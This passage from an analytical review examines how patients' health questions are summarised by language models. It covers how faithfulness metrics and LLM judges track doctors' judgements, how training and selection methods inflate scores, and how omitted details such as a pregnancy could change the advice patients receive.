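The faithful summary comes last on all three measures. On ROUGE, the best score goes to the summary with the missing pregnancy, arguably the most dangerous of the five. MEDCON gives a perfect score to the summary that presents lisinopril as a cough remedy, because all four concepts are there and the measure ignores how they relate. (The MEDCON column assumes that the software finds one concept for each drug, condition or symptom, and treats "dry cough" and "blood pressure" as different entries from "cough" and "hypertension". Real software might match them differently.)

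BERTScore is more tolerant of paraphrase. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. The software then pairs each word in the summary with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. It calculates recall the same way, starting from the words in the reference. "Quit" therefore gets credit for matching "stop". But words that appear in similar contexts, such as lisinopril and losartan, have similar embeddings even when the difference matters medically.

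BERTScores also tend to fall within a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues tested four versions of the PEGASUS model on health questions. The versions scored between 0.740 and 0.749, while the number of their summaries that all three doctors accepted ranged from 54 to 66 out of 100. The version with the highest BERTScore was not the one the doctors preferred.

### Scores that need only the patient's message

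In real use there is no reference summary. SummaC and AlignScore do not need one because they compare the summary with the source, which here is the patient's own message.

SummaC uses natural language inference, in which a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its simpler version scores each sentence of the summary against every sentence of the original, then averages the best score for each summary sentence. AlignScore compares each sentence of the summary with a passage of a few hundred words from the original, so it can combine facts from different parts of a message. Its model was trained on several kinds of text-matching task.

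Both methods check only whether the message supports the summary, so a summary that omits important details can pass. "Should I stop lisinopril for hypertension because of a cough?" omits the patient's pregnancy, but it contains nothing that she didn't write or clearly imply. Omitting the pregnancy could even raise the score, since it leaves one fewer detail to support. The unanswerable question "Should I stop taking it?" would score higher still, because those are her exact words.

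Adding heart failure to the summary should lower both scores, because nothing in the message supports it. Inventing the swelling should lower them too, but SummaC could miss that error. Although the message says there is no swelling, the software keeps only the best match for each summary sentence. The patient's first sentence, which mentions the pregnancy, the drug and the blood pressure, might match well enough to hide the contradiction.

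Natural language inference is also poorly suited to question summaries, because a question is neither true nor false and, strictly speaking, can't follow from another text. The software still returns a score, but its meaning is less clear. This may be one reason average scores for question summaries are low, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 out of 1, even for systems that researchers describe as the best available.

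### How closely the scores follow doctors' judgements

Zhang and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to compare three faithfulness scores with their doctors' judgements of FaMeSumm's summaries of health questions. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Score | How it works | Correlation with doctors | Faithful summary scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
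| QuestEval | Generates questions and checks whether both texts give the same answers | 0.067 | 55% of pairs |
| FaR | Compares medical terms | 0.171 | 62% of pairs |
| SummaC | Natural language inference | 0.312 | 71% of pairs |

The figures in the last column are converted from the published correlations and were not themselves published. The conversion assumes that the researchers correlated the scores with the majority verdict (76 summaries faithful, 24 unfaithful). On that assumption, SummaC would score a randomly chosen faithful summary above a randomly chosen unfaithful one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With such an uneven split, even a score that separated the two groups perfectly could reach a correlation of only about 0.74, so the published correlations slightly understate how well the scores perform.

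These correlations are still weak. With 100 summaries, SummaC's correlation with the doctors' judgments plausibly lies between roughly 0.12 and 0.48, and the correlations for the other two scores can't be distinguished from zero. Some of this weakness arises because the doctors often disagreed with each other, which limits how well any score can predict their judgments. But they judged faithfulness by contradictions and unsupported statements, which SummaC is designed to detect, so it would probably agree less often with doctors who also counted omissions.

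Van Veen and colleagues found correlations of about 0.2 between automatic scores and physicians' preferences. The physicians compared GPT-4's summaries with experts' and did not label each one faithful or unfaithful, so the two studies support each other but measure slightly different things.

A score that judges single summaries poorly can still rank whole systems correctly, because errors average out. Zhang and colleagues' results are only weak evidence of this. FaR ranks the four PEGASUS versions in the same order as the number of summaries that all three doctors accepted, but the paper reports eight automatic scores and two ways of counting the doctors' votes. With only four systems to rank, about one exact match would be expected by chance.

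### Language models as judges

A large language model can check a summary against the patient's message. *FocusMed* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, to split each summary into atomic facts, the smallest separate statements in it, and classify each as supported or unsupported by the message. The faithfulness score is the share of facts classified as supported.

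They also ran the check in reverse, which few others do. DeepSeek-R1 split the patient's message into atomic facts and marked which ones the summary covered. The coverage score is the share of facts covered. It can detect an omission, but it weights every fact equally. The pregnant patient's message contains about 14 facts, including the sister's opinion and the lost sleep. The faithful summary covers 5 of them, for a score of 0.36, and the one without the pregnancy covers 4, for a score of 0.29. If the second summary included the sister's opinion, it would also cover 5 facts and score 0.36, despite omitting the pregnancy.

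Liu and colleagues did not compare DeepSeek-R1's verdicts with doctors'. The best evidence that a model can match doctors comes from a related task, judging answers to patients. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant at the Mayo Clinic that answers questions about surgery and recovery. Between March and August 2026, 112 patients had 1,285 exchanges with it. Two physicians rated each exchange independently and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the same exchanges.

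| Physicians' verdict | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 878 | 50 | 928 |
| Incorrect | 35 | 322 | 357 |

The judge flagged 90% of the responses that the physicians considered incorrect and 5% of the good ones. Across the study's four categories, which also record whether the question was within the assistant's scope, the judge and physicians agreed 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. They agreed much more closely than the three doctors in the FaMeSumm study did with one another.

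Several things made the Mayo task easier than checking summaries of patients' messages. The judge received excerpts from approved clinical guidance, whereas no approved guidance lists what a 15-word summary of a stranger's message must keep. The team had refined the judge's instructions on 132 simulated questions. The physicians' "incorrect" category also included unnecessary emergency advice and failures to find any answer, some of which are probably easy to spot.

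The flags would also be less useful where errors are rarer. In the Mayo data, 28% of responses were wrong, and 87% of the judge's flags were justified. If 2% of question summaries were wrong and the judge performed equally well, only about a quarter of its flags would be justified, and reviewers might start to ignore them.

Another concern is that the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also wrote the assistant's answers. Collaco and colleagues acknowledge that judges can favour text from their own model and can struggle with subtle but clinically important mistakes. A model that gives too little weight to a detail when writing an answer may well do the same when judging it.

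The text given to the judge matters even more. Collaco and colleagues gave their judge the patient's question. A judge given only a summary that omitted the pregnancy would approve the reassuring answer about a cough, because that answer suits the question as summarized. The judge's instructions also matter. The checker of clinical notes, for example, was originally instructed not to flag missing information.

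### Training on deliberately altered summaries

FaMeSumm trains a model on faithful and unfaithful summaries of the same message to prevent errors. For each message, Zhang and colleagues build a positive set of faithful summaries and a negative set of unfaithful ones. The positive set contains one or more sentences copied from the message, plus the reference summary if all its medical terms appear in the message. If the set needs more examples, the software paraphrases a copied sentence by translating it into German and back.

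The negative set contains references with medical terms that the message lacks, plus altered versions of the reference. The alterations are simple:

- replace a medical term with a random one, or add a random one at the start or end
- change a number, so that "5 doses" becomes "6 doses"
- swap the named things in the summary with each other
- add or remove a "not" (in the Chinese data only).

The model represents each summary as a list of numbers, h, by averaging its internal output over all the words. Training then minimises this contrastive loss:

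$$L = -\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \in P} \; \sum_{b \in P,\, b \neq a} \log \frac{s(a,b)}{\sum_{c \neq a} s(a,c)}, \qquad s(a,b) = e^{\cos(h_a,\, h_b)/\tau}$$

Here n is the number of summaries in P, a and b are two of them, and c runs over every summary in both sets except a.

The cosine, cos, measures how similar two representations are, with a maximum of 1. The numerator compares two faithful summaries, and the denominator adds up the comparisons with every other summary, faithful or not. The loss is therefore small when faithful summaries resemble each other and differ from the altered ones. The temperature, τ, controls how sensitive the loss is to differences.

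Suppose two faithful summaries have a similarity of 0.8, and one altered summary also has a similarity of 0.8 to the first. The fraction is then one half, which adds 0.69 to the loss. If τ is 0.5 and training lowers the altered summary's similarity from 0.8 to 0.2, the fraction rises to 0.77 and adds 0.26 instead.

None of the alterations removes a detail, so the model is trained on examples of the wrong drug and the wrong dose but never learns that a summary without the pregnancy is a bad one. The positive examples may even train it to treat such a summary as good. For the constructed message, the software could copy the sentence about the dry cough and the sister's opinion as a faithful example because that sentence shares a medical term with the reference, even though it mentions neither the pregnancy nor lisinopril.

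A second loss term partly compensates. It rewards the model for giving high scores to the medical terms in the reference, to the two words before each term, and to negative words such as "not":

$$\mathcal{L}_{MKI} = -b_m \cdot p$$

b_m counts how often each of those words appears in the reference, and p is the model's average score for each word in its vocabulary. The full training objective is a weighted sum of both terms and the standard loss for predicting the reference. In one of the paper's examples, FaMeSumm kept "birth defects" where plain PEGASUS lost it. But this only protects details in the reference, so it would not help with the calcium that the pseudogout reference left out.

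The gains were small and uneven. With PEGASUS, the doctors accepted only a few more summaries, and SummaC rose from 0.43 to 0.44. With BioBART, a model trained on medical text, SummaC fell slightly, from 0.48 to 0.47.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Better Late Than Never*, present MEDAL, a method that corrects a summary after another model has written it. The summarising model does not need retraining, which is convenient for a clinic that buys one from a vendor. For training, one model fills blanks in reference summaries with plausible but wrong terms, and a second model learns to correct them. The blanks replace medical terms, relationships, quantities and negations. In 40% of the training examples, the summary is already correct, so the second model also learns when to make no changes. As with FaMeSumm, none of the training examples has a detail missing.

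### Marking the focus and selecting sentences

Liu and colleagues designed FocusMed to stop models from losing the focus of the question. They first prompt a language model to extract up to two medications and two symptoms from the message, with a reason for each. Software compares the key phrases in the output with phrases in the message, and if any is too dissimilar, the model tries again. The extracted focus and the full message then go to a second model, which the researchers trained to write summaries.

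In one example from the FocusMed paper, a patient wanted to know whether their symptoms were connected with methotrexate, a drug for arthritis and some cancers. A trained model without the focus step left out the drug's name and wrote a question about side effects in general, while FocusMed kept the name. Adding the focus also raised the SummaC score of LLaMA 3.1, a small open model, from 0.53 to 0.58 on 100 test questions.

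Extracting only medications and symptoms is a weakness. Liu and colleagues chose this restriction because most of the questions are about those, and their experimental results supported it. For the constructed message, the extracted focus would probably be lisinopril, cough and high blood pressure. It would leave out the pregnancy, which is neither a medication nor a symptom. The same is true of a patient's age or an allergy. The second model could still find the pregnancy in the full message, but the added text would direct its attention to other details.

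FocusMed also left out a number, describing flu-like symptoms that a patient had had for more than 13 days as prolonged or persistent. A doctor might interpret "prolonged" as anything from a week to several months.

Abrar and colleagues shorten the message before the model summarises it. Medical entity recognition software finds the names of drugs, diseases and symptoms, and an algorithm called TextRank then selects sentences that contain these names or words related to the question. With this step, their trained model's consistency scores rose from 0.31 to 0.37 on SummaC and from 38.5 to 45.7 out of 100 on AlignScore.

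Losing a sentence at this stage is more serious than failing to highlight it, because the summarising model never receives it. The software would probably keep the mention of pregnancy in the constructed message, since "pregnant" is in the same sentence as "lisinopril". If the patient had written "we're expecting in June" in a separate sentence, the software might find no medical term there and drop it. The summary would then omit the pregnancy but still be consistent with the selected text.

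### Why a score used for selection is no independent test

Abrar and colleagues also had their model write three summaries of each question and kept the best one. They tried two ways of choosing.

| Method | ROUGE-1 | SummaC | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| One summary | 47.1 | 0.37 | 45.7 |
| Best of three by ROUGE-1 | 50.5 | 0.40 | 39.2 |
| Best of three by SummaC | 48.3 | 0.57 | 45.9 |

Each score rises most when it is used to choose the winner. The SummaC score reaches 0.57 when SummaC is used for the choice, but only 0.40 when ROUGE is used. AlignScore, which should also measure consistency with the message, rises by just 0.3 points on a 100-point scale when SummaC is used.

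Some of the rise in SummaC would happen even if the three summaries were equally faithful, because their scores would still vary. The highest of three random draws from a bell curve is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If the three summaries' scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.24, choosing the highest would by itself raise the average from 0.37 to 0.57. Choosing by SummaC may still help a little, since the score is somewhat related to doctors' judgements. But the 0.57 doesn't measure that benefit, and no doctor compared the selected summaries with unselected ones.

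Another problem with choosing by ROUGE is that it requires the reference summary. A clinic has no reference for a patient's new message, so it could never achieve the 50.5 this way.

Abrar and colleagues list a ROUGE-1 of 50.5 and a SummaC of 0.57 in the same row of their comparison with earlier work, but no single method achieved both. The FaMeSumm results in that comparison also match results from a different test set, which is apparently harder than MeQSum. Liu and colleagues ran an older model, BART, on both sets, and its ROUGE-L was 0.29 on the harder one and 0.50 on MeQSum. The difference between the test sets could account for most of Abrar and colleagues' apparent lead over FaMeSumm on ROUGE.

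FocusMed chooses among four candidate summaries using a weighted sum of faithfulness, conciseness and coverage. DeepSeek-R1 scores faithfulness and coverage for this selection, so SummaC is at least a separate check. The gain on SummaC was much smaller, from 0.58 for the best single candidate system to 0.60 with selection. Simply asking a language model to pick the best summary gave nearly the same result.

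Liu and colleagues searched for the weights that worked best on each dataset. For MeQSum, these were 0.3 for faithfulness, 0.4 for conciseness and 0.3 for coverage. For the pregnant patient, leaving the pregnancy out of the summary would lower the coverage part of the total by only about 0.02, which a small gain in conciseness could cancel out.

FocusMed has a large lead over MEDAL on SummaC, scoring 0.60 against 0.50 on the same test questions. Liu and colleagues write that this proves FocusMed's advantage in faithfulness. It may well be the better system, but the score can't prove it because SummaC's correlation with doctors' judgements is about 0.3.

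### The ArchEHR-QA 2026 competition

Hosen and colleagues' Gemini system won question interpretation, the question-rewriting part of the ArchEHR-QA competition. In their announcement, the organisers set the 15-word limit and gave entrants a week with the test questions, starting on January 19, 2026.

The test set for question interpretation had 47 cases, although the teams' papers give different sizes. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* gives 47, while *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* gives 147. The organisers' description of the data, in *ArchEHR-QA* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026), lists 20 development cases, 100 test cases from the previous year and 47 new ones. According to *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Yurt, Karl and colleagues, 2026), question interpretation used only the new cases, and a different part of the competition used both test sets, which total 147 cases.

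The overall score is the plain average of ROUGE-L (in a variant for longer texts), BERTScore, AlignScore and MEDCON, each out of 100. These are the top five of the 13 teams.

| Team | Overall | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | AlignScore | MEDCON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthNLP_Retrievers (Hosen and colleagues) | 31.2 | 35.3 | 46.8 | 24.0 | 18.7 |
| KPSCMI | 30.8 | 27.8 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| OptiMed | 29.9 | 28.8 | 43.1 | 27.7 | 19.9 |
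| Neural | 28.9 | 31.3 | 43.6 | 15.2 | 25.6 |
| Yale-DM-Lab | 27.1 | 28.2 | 40.6 | 19.7 | 19.8 |

The winner scored highest on wording and embedding similarity, but kept the fewest medical concepts of the five. If the organisers had averaged only AlignScore and MEDCON, KPSCMI would have won with 27.2, and Hosen and colleagues would have come third with 21.4. With 47 cases, the 0.4-point gap between first and second place is too small to mean much.

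The score of 31.2 measures only resemblance to the clinicians' questions, so it does not mean that 69% of the winner's questions were wrong. The Neural team describes AlignScore, too, as measuring agreement with the reference question, so in this competition it does not check a question against the patient's message. A question could score low because it includes a detail that the patient wrote and the clinician left out.

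A clinician's reference question can differ considerably from what the patient asked. In one case, a 48-year-old with kidney disease had a cardiac catheterization, in which doctors pass a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart, and asked, "Was this invasive, risky procedure necessary". The clinician wrote "Why was cardiac catheterization recommended to the patient?", leaving out the patient's doubt about the decision.

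The summary "Was cardiac catheterization necessary for the patient?" would be closer to what the patient asked, but its ROUGE-L would be 0.67, lower than the 0.88 for "Why was cardiac ablation recommended to the patient?", which names the wrong procedure.

Some teams trained their systems to write like the references. The Neural team's prompt for GPT-4.1 included "Why was [X] recommended to him/her?" as an example of a high-scoring pattern. The team also tuned the prompt with an automatic judge that imitated AlignScore and carried 60% of the weight. The system did well with this judge, but its official AlignScore was 15.2, the lowest of the top five. The team suggests that its questions may have been framed differently from the references.

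The Yale team had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o write candidate questions, then chose the one most like the clinicians' questions in the 20 development cases. This method's ROUGE-L was 44.6 on those same cases but fell to 28.2 on the test set. The team attributes the drop to the difficulty of writing such short questions. The test cases also lacked the hospital notes that came with the development cases, but choosing candidates that resembled the development questions probably explains part of the drop.

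Model size affected the scores less than one might expect. Yurt and colleagues ran all their models on Apple computers, so no patient data had to leave the building. Their largest model scored 25.6, and a pair of much smaller ones scored 24.6. The pair's AlignScore of 22.9 was higher than those of the Neural and Yale teams, which used far larger commercial models. Small models may be nearly as good at this task, or the scores may be too crude to show the difference.

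A few instructions in the prompts deal with faithfulness directly. The Yale team's prompt forbids words of severity or inference, such as "low", "high" or "elevated", unless the patient used them. This is a sensible guard against extrinsic errors, because changing "my blood pressure" to "elevated blood pressure" adds a finding. The pregnant patient used the word "high" herself in "high blood pressure", so it could stay. The prompt also protects words that show urgency, such as "emergency". Yurt and colleagues' prompt more broadly forbids adding any new information.

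Nobody has measured what these rules achieve. The Yale team's experiments varied the models, the reasoning steps and the method of selection, but kept the severity rule fixed. Its effect would also be hard to see in the overall score, since one added "elevated" changes a single word out of 15. The same prompt also includes an instruction to reduce procedural details to their clinical intent, which allows the models to leave things out.

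## Experiments on how a changed question changes the advice

Most scores for question summaries measure only the summary, but the advice that comes back is what matters to the patient. Far fewer researchers have studied how changing the question changes the advice.

### From a bad summary to bad advice

A search system given the question "Should I stop lisinopril for hypertension because of a cough?" will look for pages about lisinopril and coughs. Those pages may be accurate but not mention pregnancy, in which case an answer based on them would lack the pregnancy warning. The answering model in Hosen and colleagues' system is less likely to miss a detail lost from the question, because it might still find that detail in the hospital note.

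Advice can also lose a warning when no search is involved. In an example from Basu and colleagues, a person with chronic anxiety wrote that a fear of choking had kept them off solid food for four months, and that the problem had come back two weeks earlier. They did not want pills. BART's summary was "What are treatments for chronic stress and anxiety?" A good answer to that question would probably discuss medication, and would have no reason to urge the person, who may have stopped eating, to see a doctor soon.

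In other cases the answer is correct but doesn't address what the patient asked. Another person in the same dataset felt run down and suspected a vitamin B12 deficiency. They had read that it causes weight loss and poor appetite, but they were constantly hungry, and asked whether they could have it anyway. The human expert's summary was "Does Vitamin B12 deficiency cause weight loss and loss of appetite?" The correct answer is yes, which the patient already knew. They could easily take that answer to mean that their hunger rules out the deficiency, and never ask for a blood test.

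A system can also give bad advice when the summary is faithful, or when there is no summary. To show that a summary caused the bad advice, a researcher needs to know how the same system would have answered the full message.

### The 2019 retrieval experiment

Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman made this kind of comparison for a search system that looks for questions similar to the one asked and returns their answers. They ran it on 104 questions that people had sent to the National Library of Medicine, searching a collection of 47,527 questions and answers from US government health websites.

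They ran the search with three versions of each question. The first was the patient's own text. The second was a paraphrase by staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, who tried to keep as much of the patient's information as possible. The third was a short summary by a medical doctor with expertise in question answering. A doctor then graded the answers, guided by reference answers to the patients' questions. The table shows the grades for the first answer each search returned, with counts calculated from the published proportions.

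| Grade of the first answer | Patient's text | Paraphrase | Doctor's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete (3 points) | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| Correct but incomplete (2 points) | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| Incorrect but related (1 point) | 26 | 34 | 36 |
| Incorrect, or no answer (0 points) | 58 | 45 | 35 |
| Average score | 0.711 | 0.913 | 1.125 |

The doctor's summaries raised the average score by 58%. They also raised the number of questions with at least one correct answer in the top ten from 51 to 64.

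One patient with celiac disease asked whether tablets of zolmitriptan, a migraine drug, contain gluten. A search using the patient's own text returned ten answers about celiac disease, all of them wrong. A search using the summary, which left out the disease, found correct answers. The omission was harmless because whether the tablets contain gluten doesn't depend on who is asking.

The experiment is good evidence that a careful summary helps a search system of that period. It is weaker evidence about bad summaries, because it tested none. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman had a doctor write the summaries so that mistakes by summarising software would not affect the results. The experiment does show that wording alone can matter a lot, since the number of correct first answers rose from 20 to 33 with the same collection and software. A search that improves this much when "celiac disease" is left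 out could presumably get worse when "pregnant" is left out, but the experiment does not show how much harm bad summaries do.

The scoring is also a poor guide to harm. An answer that is wrong but on the right topic gets a point, and about a quarter of the improvement in the average came from more such answers. In the pregnant patient's search, advice to keep taking lisinopril for now would probably get a point, while a page about gluten would get none, even though the gluten page is much safer because she would ignore it.

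Even with a doctor's summary, the first answer was wrong or missing for 71 of the 104 questions. Most of the bad answers in this experiment therefore had causes other than a bad summary, such as a collection that lacked the answer or software that ranked it too low.

### Searching with summaries written by models

Basu and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with summaries by ten models. A small language model, Mistral 7B, graded the answers to about 50 of the 2019 questions, and people graded the answers to 30 questions. The table gives results for a few of the models. The average is the average grade of the first answer, on the same 0-to-3 scale, and the percentage is the share of questions with a correct answer (complete or not) among the top four.

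| Text used for the search | Average, model's grades | Average, people's grades | Correct in top four, model's grades | Correct in top four, people's grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's text | 0.96 | 0.73 | 68% | 60% |
| Human expert's summary | 0.98 | 0.93 | 58% | 53% |
| DeepSeek 7B's summary | 1.42 | 1.07 | 66% | 67% |
| Qwen2 7B's summary | 1.12 | 1.03 | 72% | 60% |
| PEGASUS's summary | 0.72 | 0.83 | 52% | 57% |

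When people graded the first answer, all ten models' summaries beat the patient's text. The team writes that summaries consistently outperformed the original questions, but the other results don't support this. By the grading model's grades, four of the ten did worse than the patient's text on the first answer, and eight did worse at getting a correct answer into the top four. The human experts' summaries also did worse on the top-four measure, by both sets of grades. That measure matters for current systems, which usually give the answering model several retrieved passages. With so few questions, though, most of these differences could be chance.

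Of the results here, PEGASUS's come closest to measuring the harm from poor summaries. Human raters also scored its summaries lowest for factual correctness among the six models they rated, at 3.39 out of 5. But Qwen2's summaries scored only 3.41 and were among the best for searching. The comparison is rough because the raters saw a different set of questions. Still, a summary that misstates the patient's situation can work well in a search if it resembles something in the library. High retrieval scores are therefore weak evidence that summaries are faithful.

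### One missing detail

Some details matter much more than others. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (Parekh, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 100 questions in which a single fact about the patient changes the correct answer. The usual antibiotic for Lyme disease is doxycycline, but for a pregnant patient it is amoxicillin. For suspected appendicitis, the preferred scan is CT in an adult and ultrasound in a child. In 57 of the questions, the deciding fact is another illness or a failing organ, and in 16 it is a stage of life such as pregnancy or childhood.

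Each question comes with two answers, one for the patient described and one that would be right if the fact were absent. A competent system should give the second answer when a summary drops the fact. The set shows how an omission can lead a system with good medical knowledge to give bad advice, but it can't show how often this happens, because the team selected questions with this property. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the candidate questions. Three medically trained reviewers checked 30 of them, and all three agreed about the accuracy of the answer for only two-thirds. One of the printed examples fails the team's own definition, because it asks which antidepressant is contraindicated in patients with bulimia and makes no sense without the bulimia.

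A cautious model might notice that something is missing and ask about it. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested this by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. A good response would acknowledge the gap, express suitable uncertainty or ask a question, rather than answer confidently as if nothing were missing.

When models from other companies did the judging, Claude Opus 4.8 gave confident answers 8% of the time, Grok 4.3 21%, GPT-5.5 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 33%. When GPT-5.5 judged its own answers, its rate was 14%. Clinicians were stricter than most of the model judges. Two independent clinicians read a sample of 50 responses without knowing which model had written them, and rated 48% and 30% of them too confident. The four model judges rated 16% to 34% of the same responses too confident.

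These results come closer than any others here to measuring what an omission does to an answer, but the cuts were crude. Afrasyab checked 33 of the shortened messages and found that 24 broke off in the middle of a word, an obvious sign that text is missing. The clinicians did not rate responses lower when this sign was absent, as it would be in a fluent summary. They approved of 83% and 75% of the responses to messages with a clean ending, against 42% and 68% of the others. But the clean group had only 12 responses, and some of its messages may still have been answerable, as 14 of the 33 were in the full check. The study also did not measure whether the confident answers were wrong or would have hurt anyone.

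Rewriting the question again cannot repair an omission, because better wording can't supply a fact about the patient that the system never received (*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, 2026). The system can get the fact by asking the patient. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran four studies with 163 participants in total and found that people valued a model's questions about their situation, even when the questions delayed the answer by several turns. The pregnant patient would find it strange to be asked whether she was pregnant, having just said so, but her reply would restore the missing fact. A system that only passes the summary along and returns an answer gives her no chance to correct the omission.

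### Positive and negative wording

A summary can keep every fact and still change the question's slant. The clinician did this by turning a patient's doubt about whether a catheterization was necessary into a question about why doctors recommended it. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how much such changes affect the answers.

The experiment used 6,614 pairs of questions about treatments, each with a positive and a negative version, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" Some pairs added social pressure, such as a friend saying the treatment had or had not worked. Eight models answered: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Llama models, two Qwen3 models and two versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, which is trained for medicine. Each model received the same summaries of clinical trials for both questions in a pair, so a difference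 in the answers could not come from different search results.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each answer by whether it described the outcome with the treatment as higher, lower, the same or uncertain. As a baseline, the team asked each model the positive question twice.

| Questions | Same question twice: agreement | Positive and negative: agreement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
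| All technical questions | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 |
| Conversations of four turns | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 |

The overall effect is statistically very clear but fairly small, at about one additional disagreement in every 24 pairs. The baseline is arguably more worrying, since the models reached a different conclusion about 24% of the time even when the question was unchanged. A disagreement need not be a contradiction, as one answer could be "higher" and the other "uncertain". If an experiment compared only one answer to a good summary with one answer to a bad summary, researchers could mistake this random variation for an effect of the summary.

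The gap between positive and negative wording generally widened as conversations went on. By the fourth turn, the simulated patient was thanking the model for its supposed advice and announcing a decision to take or avoid the treatment. Rewriting the medical terms at about a fifth-grade reading level made no statistically detectable difference to the gap, which was 3.6 points for the plain-language questions and 4.6 for the matching technical ones.

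Some of the question pairs are less equivalent than the team intended. Studies can show that a treatment helps a condition and also causes harm, so a model could properly say yes to both versions of the question. This could make the effect of wording look larger than it is. However, fixing the evidence probably makes the effect smaller than in real use. Yun and colleagues note that different wording may lead a search system to different documents, which could also change the answer.

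The result applies to question summaries, which could add a slant that the patient's message lacked or remove one it had. For example, a summary might leave out the sister who blames the tablets or the friend who is convinced a supplement works. A shift of a few percentage points is minor compared with swapping the treatment for a pregnant patient's Lyme disease.

### Errors in the answer when the message is intact

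Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, studied AI-drafted replies to patients' actual messages, so a faulty summary could not have caused any errors. Six primary care clinicians at Ohio State University volunteered for a trial of Epic's drafting tool between September 2023 and April 2024. The tool ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. Staff refined its instructions over several rounds, and two physicians assessed 201 replies from the final rounds. Most were replies to general messages, and the clerical messages concerned matters such as paperwork, medication requests and test results.

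| What the physicians found | General (139 replies) | Clerical (62 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Reply did not address what the patient needed to know | 34 (24%) | 24 (39%) |
| Information was simply wrong | 11 (8%) | 10 (16%) |
| Useful questions to the patient | 42 (30%) | 1 (2%) |
| Questions that were out of place or redundant | 52 (37%) | 8 (13%) |

Of the 201 replies, 58 (29%) missed the patient's need for information, nearly three times the number that contained plainly wrong information. One patient asked about donating a kidney, and the reply was about donating blood. No summary was involved, but a summary that lost the focus of the question could have led to the same error. A clinic that gives the model the full message therefore removes one source of this error, but the error can still occur.

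The replies asked useful questions in 43 cases (21%) and poor ones in 60 (30%), with some replies doing both. Some of the poor questions focused on a side issue, and others were unnecessary given what the patient had written. These figures do not measure how often the tool failed to ask something it should have asked, because the physicians assessed questioning only where it was relevant to the reply and defined its faults mainly by the questions that appeared. The counts in the first two rows are slightly high, since a fault counted if either physician marked it. The staff also chose the patients' messages for variety, so the percentages may not match those for an ordinary inbox.

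GPT-3.5 is old, and newer models surely confuse kidneys with blood less often, but they still fail to ask patients for more information. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) compared Claude, Gemini, Llama and GPT-4o, and found that their most common fault was not taking a history, which means asking about the patient's background and symptoms. Their answers can also lack safety information. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) links such failures in mental health replies to questions that contain complex information or strong emotion. A short, calm summary of such a question might help the model, unless the emotion was a sign of an emergency.

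A physician is sometimes right to answer a different question from the one the patient asked. *MedRedFlag* (2026) collects cases from Reddit in which physicians did this deliberately, usually to correct a false assumption. If a summary omits the assumption, such as the belief that losartan is safe in pregnancy, the physician has no chance to correct it.

### Planted errors

The most direct test would be to put known errors into question summaries and measure the harm in the answers. A search found no study that does this, but researchers have planted errors in other kinds of text and tracked how they affected what a model wrote next.

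*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a possible diagnosis that a medical record did not support, then had a model summarise the record. They also made a control version of each record with a harmless rewording in place of the diagnosis. They counted an error as passed on only if the condition appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in the summary of the control. This comparison is a sensible guard against the random variation that Yun and colleagues found. However, the experiment examined only the summaries and did not test whether the errors changed the advice a patient would receive.

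In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models on 144 constructed conversations outside medicine. They inserted a false statement into an assistant's earlier answer and let it affect the rest of the conversation through the assistant's stored memory, the user's next question, or both. The error's influence generally faded, but it lasted longer when the error had entered the memory. Sometimes the assistant stopped mentioning the error but still repeated it when asked about it directly.

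They then tried to reverse the error. Correcting the user's questions removed 27.5% of the remaining error, correcting the memory removed 70.2%, and correcting both removed 98.3%. If health assistants behave similarly, a patient who notices an invented heart failure in a summary would also need to make sure it is gone from the assistant's memory, because rewording the next question would leave most of the error in place.

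## Controlled studies of clinicians reviewing AI output

An error in a question summary, or in the advice based on it, does no harm if a clinician spots it in time. Hospitals and software vendors rely heavily on clinician review as a safeguard. But AHRQ, the US government's health research agency, points out that it works only if people review effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

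Researchers have tested clinicians as reviewers of drafted replies, scans, diagnostic advice and the notes of an AI system that interviews patients. None of these is a question summary, so the results are indirect evidence, but they give some idea of which errors reviewers miss and how often.

### What a test of review has to measure

The number of errors that get past a reviewer depends on the catch rate, the share of them that the reviewer corrects or rejects:

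$$\text{errors left} = \text{outputs} \times \text{error rate} \times (1 - \text{catch rate})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes 1,000 question summaries, 5% of them are wrong, and clinicians catch 40% of the wrong ones. The clinicians would catch 20 of the 50 wrong summaries and miss 30.

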